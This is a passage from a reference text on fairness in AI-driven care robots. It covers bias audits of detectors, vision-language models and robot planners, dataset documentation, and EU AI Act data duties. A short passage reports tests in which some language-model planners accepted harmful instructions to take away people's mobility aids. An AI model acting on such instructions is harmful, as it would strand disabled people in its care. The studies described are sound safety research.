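The developer could make the robot warn more readily about residents without frames until both groups had a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the robot still missed 20% of falls in that group, it would give 160 false alarms and 160 correct warnings, and precision would fall to 50%. In practice, warning more readily would also catch some of the missed falls, so the two groups would then differ in miss rate instead of false-alarm rate. The developer could also make the robot warn less readily about residents with frames, but more of them would fall without a warning.

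No calculation can determine which measure should be equal. If a warning only makes the robot walk beside a resident, a false alarm does little harm, and missed falls matter more. If a warning leads staff to lock her door, false alarms matter much more.

The records of falls may also be wrong. If staff watch residents with walking frames more closely, they will record more of those residents' minor falls, and the robot will overestimate their risk of falling.

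The same identity can test whether differing rates of impairment explain the screening models' gap in false alarms. Healthy multilingual speakers were about 2.5 times as likely as healthy monolingual ones to be wrongly flagged as impaired. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the odds of impairment would have to be about 2.5 times as high among multilingual speakers to produce this gap. For example, if 20% of the monolingual participants were impaired, about 39% of the multilingual ones would have to be.

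### People in front of the camera

A robot that does not detect a person cannot serve them and may drive into them. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier audits in which person detectors, a component of social robots, were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin.

Such audits usually count misses in single images, but a moving robot receives many images per second. A detector that misses a resident in one image because of a reflection will probably find her in the next, but if it never learned what a person in a wheelchair looks like from behind, it may miss her in all of them. A good paired test for a care home would be to film the same person crossing the same room on foot and in a wheelchair, and measure how long the detector takes to find her each time.

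Models can also judge people by their appearance. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 5,010 photographs of faces, asking in five ways whether each person had each of 100 traits, such as being loyal or vulgar. The models tended to associate negative traits with darker skin and positive ones with lighter skin.

Malik and colleagues summarise the results in a bias score from 0 to 100, and all five models scored 98 or more. The score is the percentage of traits for which groups differ significantly, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. A trait counts if the difference is significant at the 5% level for any one of the five wordings, so even an unbiased model would score above zero by chance. It would score about 23 if the five tests were independent, but probably less in practice because the tests share the same photographs.

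With thousands of photographs, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. A score of 98 therefore shows that differences are common, but not that they are large. The groups consist of different people, so expression, clothing and lighting may explain part of the differences.

The gaps did not always favour the more powerful group. One model, LLaVA-1.5, was more likely than average to attribute each of the 50 negative traits to men, and was not more likely than average to attribute any of them to women. The wording of the question also changed the answers. The photographs included nobody under 20 or over 69, because the researchers had ethical concerns about testing bias on these groups, so the results do not cover most care-home residents.

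### Language models that plan for robots

A robot acts on such judgements. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt and colleagues tested a robot program that used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. They gave a simulated robot commands that mentioned, for example, a doctor or a criminal, and it chose between pictures of people's faces. It selected women as doctors significantly less often than men. A face contains no evidence of a person's job or crimes, so the robot should have declined to choose.

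Azeem, Hundt and colleagues extended this work to language models that plan a robot's tasks. In one common design, a developer lists the robot's possible actions, and a language model estimates how likely each action is to help with the task. The researchers added personal details, such as nationality, religion or disability, to prompts about rescue, help at home, facial expressions and how close the robot should come, and compared the results. Models labelled people as untrustworthy when they were described as "gypsy" or "mute", but not when they were described as "European" or "able-bodied".

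The disability result is particularly worrying for a care home, where the robot's instructions might well mention that a resident has difficulty speaking. The comparison of "gypsy" with "European" is harder to interpret, because "gypsy" is often an insult and web text that contains it may be unusually hostile. Repeating the test with "Roma" could show how much of the effect comes from the word itself.

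The team also gave the models harmful instructions, in a test that did not compare groups. Some models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids, which could leave a wheelchair user stranded but would not affect someone who walks unaided. A failure of basic safety can therefore harm one group much more than another. A later version of the study appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025.

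*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested a navigation task in which a robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two people in human resources. Their offices were equally far away. They were described to the model as Tom, a 25-year-old Asian, and Mary, a 55-year-old American. Over 100 runs, three OpenAI models kept choosing Mary.

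Liu's team calls this unfair because Mary gets all the work, but suggests that the models considered her more experienced. The decision could therefore be seen as a favourable judgement of her, though with an unwelcome result. The test changes name, gender, age and origin together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Mary was also listed second, and models can favour an answer because of its position.

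Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the choices became more even when the researchers randomised the personal details. They used differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to hide a person's true details. For a detail with two possible values, the standard method keeps the true value with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), where a lower ε gives more privacy. It keeps the true value 95% of the time at ε = 3, 73% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 0, which is no better than chance.

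This remedy works when personal details are irrelevant, as they probably are for delivering a document. But a robot should not randomise the information that one resident is deaf or that another cannot swallow tablets. Liu's team acknowledges that strong privacy protection can make decisions worse when a task depends on such information.

These planning results come from prompts (Azeem's team), simulation (Hundt's earlier work) and a digital scan of a building (Liu's team), not from physical robots. They show the commands a planner might send a robot, but the robot's other components could change the outcome. A safety rule might block a harmful action, or an inaccurate person detector might add a second disadvantage. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to run the same task on a complete robot, with volunteers playing residents who differ in one detail.

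### Small and reversed gaps

Some tests find little difference between groups of speakers. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions and found that the speaker's gender and accent had relatively little effect on their answers. The language and the order of the options had much larger effects. In one set of results for English, accuracy ranged only from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the options lowered accuracy by 1 to 5.25 percentage points, depending on the voice.

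This result does not necessarily contradict the large effects in *VIBE*. A model can choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question whoever is speaking, but the tone, detail and assumptions of its open-ended advice can still vary with the speaker. A robot that passes a multiple-choice test may therefore still give some residents less helpful advice.

An accent can also improve a model's answers. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) used generated voices to ask models about the cultures of several Asian countries. One Qwen model was 2.8% more accurate when the questions had an Indonesian accent than when they were in standard English, and 3.6% more accurate when they had a Japanese accent. The researchers attribute this to training data in which accented English often occurs with places and customs from the same country, so the accent serves as a clue.

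A resident's Japanese accent helps the robot answer her when she asks about a Japanese festival, but it could mislead the robot if she has lived in Manchester for sixty years and asks what to cook for Christmas. A test that measured only the average effect of her accent might find no gap, because the benefit on one topic could cancel the harm on another.

### From a gap to its cause

Several faults besides too few training examples of a group can make a system serve that group badly. People often conclude that a lack of examples is the cause, which is a reasonable first guess.

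| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Too few examples of the group | Retrain with more examples, and compare with a model that received the same amount of other data |
| Model design | Train different designs on the same data |
| Later training | Test versions saved before and after it |
| Prompt | Reword the question and change the order of the options |
| Microphone or camera | Repeat the test with other equipment |

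The amount of data is a poor predictor on its own, as Gemma 3's better mathematics results in Swahili than in Japanese showed.

To narrow down the cause, Koenecke's team looked at short phrases that both Black and white speakers had used. The gap was as large for these phrases as for the interviews as a whole, so differences in grammar and vocabulary could not explain it. The fault was probably in how the systems handled the sounds. Training on too few recordings of Black speakers would explain that well, but the team could not retrain the companies' systems to test this.

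#### Looking inside the models

Yang examined several stages of a language model to find the cause of the accuracy gap between African American Language and standard English. A model may read "building" as one token but "buildin'" as three. Across several models, African American Language needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English. Yang then made nine models read both versions of the text one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

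How the models divided words during the test was therefore not the main cause. But they had all learned from text divided in the usual way, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on single characters would have the same gap.

The models also predicted the dialect less accurately. Their average loss was 0.56 higher on it, so their perplexity was about 75% higher. Yang also calculated how training on each text would change a model's parameters. The changes from the standard English and dialect versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. What a model learns from a text in standard English may therefore carry over poorly to the same content in the dialect.

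Yang concludes that every stage of the process adds to the disadvantage. The measurements don't establish this, because a fault from an early stage would still appear in later stages even if they added nothing. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when the gap arose.

#### Later training and prompts

Reward models are another possible cause, because they steer later training. *Rejected Dialects* found that they predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for text in African American Language than for text in mainstream white English. They also steered conversations towards mainstream white English, even when the user wrote in the dialect. Yang's results were less consistent. On average, the ten reward models tested favoured standard English in problems about algorithms but the dialect in problems about logic and planning. Later training may well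 contribute to the gap, but these results don't suggest that every reward model penalises the dialect.

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Hofmann's experiment on a small scale and compared fixes that reword the prompt or have several models work together. If such a fix closes a gap in treatment, it helps users immediately, but it does not prove that the prompt caused the gap, because a careful instruction can compensate for prejudice that a model learned from its training data.

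#### Changing the data and measuring again

The most direct way to test how training data affect a system is to change the data. *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (Hill, 2026) reports that Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, and Google Research are using a dataset of African American speech to improve speech recognition. To find out how much the choice of speakers matters, they could train one recogniser with the new recordings and another with the same number of extra hours from other speakers.

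Suppose the original gap is 10 words in 100. With extra hours of general speech it falls to 9, and with the new recordings it falls to 4. More data of any kind would account for one point of the improvement, and the choice of speakers for five. The remaining four points could come from the model's design, the microphone, or the absence of some users, such as the very old, from the new dataset.

Xing and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one with a robot. They made the robot less dependent on the camera angle by adding recordings of a third object, but they did not train a second robot with an equal number of ordinary recordings for comparison. A similar experiment on how robots treat people would add recordings of handovers to wheelchair users to one robot's training data, and the same number of other handovers to another's. Both robots would then hand cups to people who use wheelchairs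 and people who do not.

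## Documentation and legal duties for training data

A developer can document missing people or situations only after identifying them, and the data files often lack the information needed to do so. A file of arm movements does not include whether the operator was left-handed, and a stored label does not show how many annotators disagreed with it. Someone has to write these facts down during collection, because they are hard to recover later.

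### What a dataset record should contain

Two proposals from 2018 shaped current practice. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, suggested that datasets come with datasheets, as electronic components do. In a datasheet, the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses it suits. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe the speakers, the annotators, the variety of language and the situation in which people spoke or wrote.

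The table shows invented documentation for 1,500 recordings of a remotely controlled robot arm handing a cup to a seated person. The last column gives a fault that a reader could find from each entry.

| Question | Entry | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the cup? | 24 volunteers aged 22 to 67, three of them in wheelchairs, none with a tremor | No coverage of very old people or shaking hands |
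| Who controlled the arm? | Six operators, all right-handed | No left-handed demonstrations |
| Where was the camera? | On the left for wheelchair users, on the right for everyone else | The robot may confuse the camera angle with the wheelchair |
| What did operators know that the robot didn't? | They could see both of the person's hands, but the camera showed only the cup | The robot can't learn which hand to offer the cup to |
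| What were their instructions? | Finish within 20 seconds | Operators may have hurried slow recipients |
| What did the developer remove? | 310 recordings that were slow or jerky, including 140 of the 190 with wheelchair users | The filter removed mostly one group's data |
| Who labelled the recordings, and how did the developer combine the labels? | Three students judged whether each handover looked comfortable. The majority decided, and the developer kept every vote | Narrow pool of annotators, lost minority views |

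The entry on removal is useful only because it gives separate figures for recordings with wheelchair users. If a developer wrote only "we removed 310 poor recordings", readers would not learn that the filter deleted 74% of the recordings with wheelchair users and 13% of the others. Keeping every vote lets a later developer replace the majority rule without asking the annotators again.

In practice, records are often much less detailed. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an older analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That analysis found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card, a short document about a model's development and use, and that the cards varied widely in structure and content. Stranisci and Hardmeier also find that technical reports contain little information about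 filtering, and Xu and colleagues describe a drop in reporting on annotators.

### Tracing robot data from one version to the next

A single record of a robot's training data soon goes out of date, because developers keep testing the robot, adding recordings and retraining it. If a care-home robot starts dropping cups after an update, an engineer needs to know which recordings trained the new version and why someone accepted them.

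*RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that keeps these links. An AI model reviews each recorded attempt, notes whether and where it failed, classifies it as suitable or unsuitable for training, and refers doubtful cases to a person. Before training, the software freezes the list of accepted recordings. It links the trained policy's record to that list and the test results to the policy. Rejected recordings also remain linked, so a developer who had also noted each operator's preferred hand could count how many demonstrations by left-handed operators were rejected. The records add 68 kilobytes per attempt, less than 0.1% of the recording's size.

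The team tested the review on 500 attempts at 25 tasks. Its decisions about how to use each attempt matched expert consensus for 96.4% of them. It accepted 2.1% of the attempts the experts rejected, compared with 16% for a model that simply watched the video.

For eight other tasks, experts and the software each chose 60 demonstrations from the same 100. Policies trained on the experts' choices succeeded in 93.1% of trials and those trained on the software's choices in 92.7%, a difference of two trials in 480. Excluding recording and the initial set-up, the work for a session of 30 attempts fell from about 90 minutes to 14.

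The main benefit in these tests was therefore saved labour. The tests counted a decision as correct if it matched the experts' consensus, so if the experts had all preferred fast, smooth movements, the software would have scored well by copying that preference.

### When Article 10 applies

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory. Article 10 sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or recognising emotions. The second covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the product laws listed in Annex I, if the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product.

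The main duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Rules for training data | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Article 10 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices and most other products in Section A of Annex I | Article 10, unless the product's own law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
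| High-risk AI in machinery | Matching rules that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Many care-home robots will probably count as machinery, so Article 10 will not apply directly to their makers. The new machinery rules must reflect Article 10, but their wording will determine how much a maker has to document. If a robot also recognises residents' emotions from their faces, that function could fall under Annex III, which applies from an earlier date.

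The amended Act excludes AI that serves only convenience or user assistance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The exclusion may not cover the AI in a robot that fetches cups, because the robot could injure someone by spilling hot tea on them.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same model. A medical robot launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

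### What Article 10 requires

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to manage where their data come from, how they prepare them (including annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation), what they assume the data measure, and any gaps. Developers must also look for, and take suitable steps against, biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. For AI that does not learn from data, the article covers only the test data.

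Under the binding text, data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, given what the system is for. A short summary on the same page is stricter, stating that datasets must be representative and free of errors. The binding text also requires data to have suitable statistical properties, where applicable for the groups on whom the system will be used, and to reflect the setting of use as far as the purpose requires.

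The article gives no percentages, and a sample that suits one purpose can fail another. Recordings of students might be enough for a robot that serves coffee on a campus but hardly for one in a care home. A company could also reduce the data it needs by narrowing the stated purpose, for example by excluding residents with a tremor. That would be honest but would leave those residents without the service.

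The phrase "free of errors" in Article 10 is hard to apply to human label variation. If three of ten annotators find a joke about old age offensive, the article does not settle whether their labels are errors or views that should be kept, so a company could delete them and describe this as cleaning.

Developers may also meet the requirements by combining several datasets, which is sensible because no single dataset covers everyone. But Xing and colleagues showed that a robot trained on two narrow datasets can learn to follow the camera angle instead of the instruction. A robot trained on a combined dataset can therefore treat wheelchair users wrongly even if the data includes the right number of them.

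### Sensitive data and annotators' privacy

To check whether a robot serves disabled residents worse than others, a developer must know which residents are disabled. EU law gives extra protection to data about health, ethnicity, religion and some other traits. Article 4a, added to the AI Act by the 2026 amendment, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The developer must restrict access to the protected data, keep them from other parties, record why they were necessary, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

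The European Union also extended this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as care homes, but did not require them to look for bias. The duty to delete sensitive details makes later checks harder, because a developer that retrains the robot a year later may have to collect the same details again.

Annotators have similar reasons to worry about records of their backgrounds. The panel that Sana and colleagues drew by lottery had quotas for seven traits. If each trait had four categories, there would be 16,384 possible combinations and only 1,394 raters in the pool, so many raters would probably have a combination that no one else had. Anyone who knew such a rater's traits could find her entry in a public dataset and read how she had judged questions about religion or politics. In a home with 40 residents, age and wheelchair use might be enough to identify someone.

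Publishing only the total for each trait removes most of this risk. Totals can show that most of a project's volunteers are men, but not whether men and women label the same answers differently. The developer can restrict access to the linked records and publish the results of that comparison.

Another option is to add random errors, as in the differential privacy method described earlier. Suppose each annotator's answer to "Do you have a disability?" has a 73% chance of being kept and is otherwise reversed. Analysts can estimate the share who answered yes by correcting for the average effect of the reversals. With 1,000 annotators, the estimate would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the truth, but with 40 residents it could easily be 30 points off. The method is therefore least accurate for the small groups that developers most need to check.

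These risks are a good reason not to publish complete profiles of raters, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals for a large pool.

### What general-purpose model providers must publish

A robot's planner may run on a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots. Providers of these models have a separate duty to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Providers of open-source models must publish one too.

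According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the compulsory template asks for these details:

- the types of content and their approximate amounts
- large public datasets by name, and descriptions of private ones
- the crawlers used and the top 10% of web domains scraped, with a lower limit for small companies
- any use of customers' data or artificial data
- the removal of illegal content and measures to respect copyright

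The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The template is designed largely for copyright holders and others with legal claims. The sections that the European Commission describes do not cover who the annotators were, what instructions they had or how the provider combined their labels. A robotics company could read a complete summary without learning that the raters were mostly young men. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures for a dataset's size and composition.

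Compliance was poor until enforcement began. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five public summaries of training data by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March. The AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80, including summaries from all three companies. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines helped.

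The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but whose summaries it couldn't find. Four of them are Google's Gemini Robotics models, including ER 2, the planner described at the start of this reference. The lab calls this list preliminary, and summaries can be hard to find.

Many of the published summaries contain little that an auditor could use. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the snapshot they used, so outsiders can't rerun a filter on the same pages. Some summaries stated only that the company "may use" a measure against illegal content.

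The lab has graded 64 summaries so far. Fifteen received an A or B for transparency, most of them from smaller developers such as Pleias and the makers of Apertus. For usefulness, 27 received a D+ or lower, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The grades measure how well a company describes its data, so a clear summary of a badly skewed dataset could still earn an A.

### Whether records change the data

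Critics object that documenting data may not change it. For example, readers know from the documentation that nearly all of OpenAssistant's volunteers were men, but documenting this did not bring in any women.

Records let other people find and sometimes repair faults in a dataset. Sana and colleagues could reweight the raters in PRISM only because the dataset listed the raters' backgrounds. Readers of the DICES study can see that its quality checks removed far more men than women.

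Another experiment in *RoboLineage* comes closest to a direct test. Robots learned to stack cubes and open a drawer over three rounds of new demonstrations. Before each round, a program recommended which demonstrations people should record next. One version of the program could use the records of earlier rounds, while the other had only the latest results. People then recorded the same number of demonstrations for each version.

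| Who chose the next recordings | Stacking success | Drawer success |
|---|---|---|
| Program without earlier records | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Program with earlier records | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Human expert | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not measure the individual effects of the frozen lists or the links between recordings and policies. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a history of failures can lead to better choices of data.

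In that experiment, the records directly determined what people recorded next. A datasheet on a company's website influences the data only if someone who can pay for new recordings reads it. Neither Article 53 nor the summary template requires a provider to collect anything new. Article 10 goes further by requiring a developer that finds a gap preventing compliance to work out how to address it.
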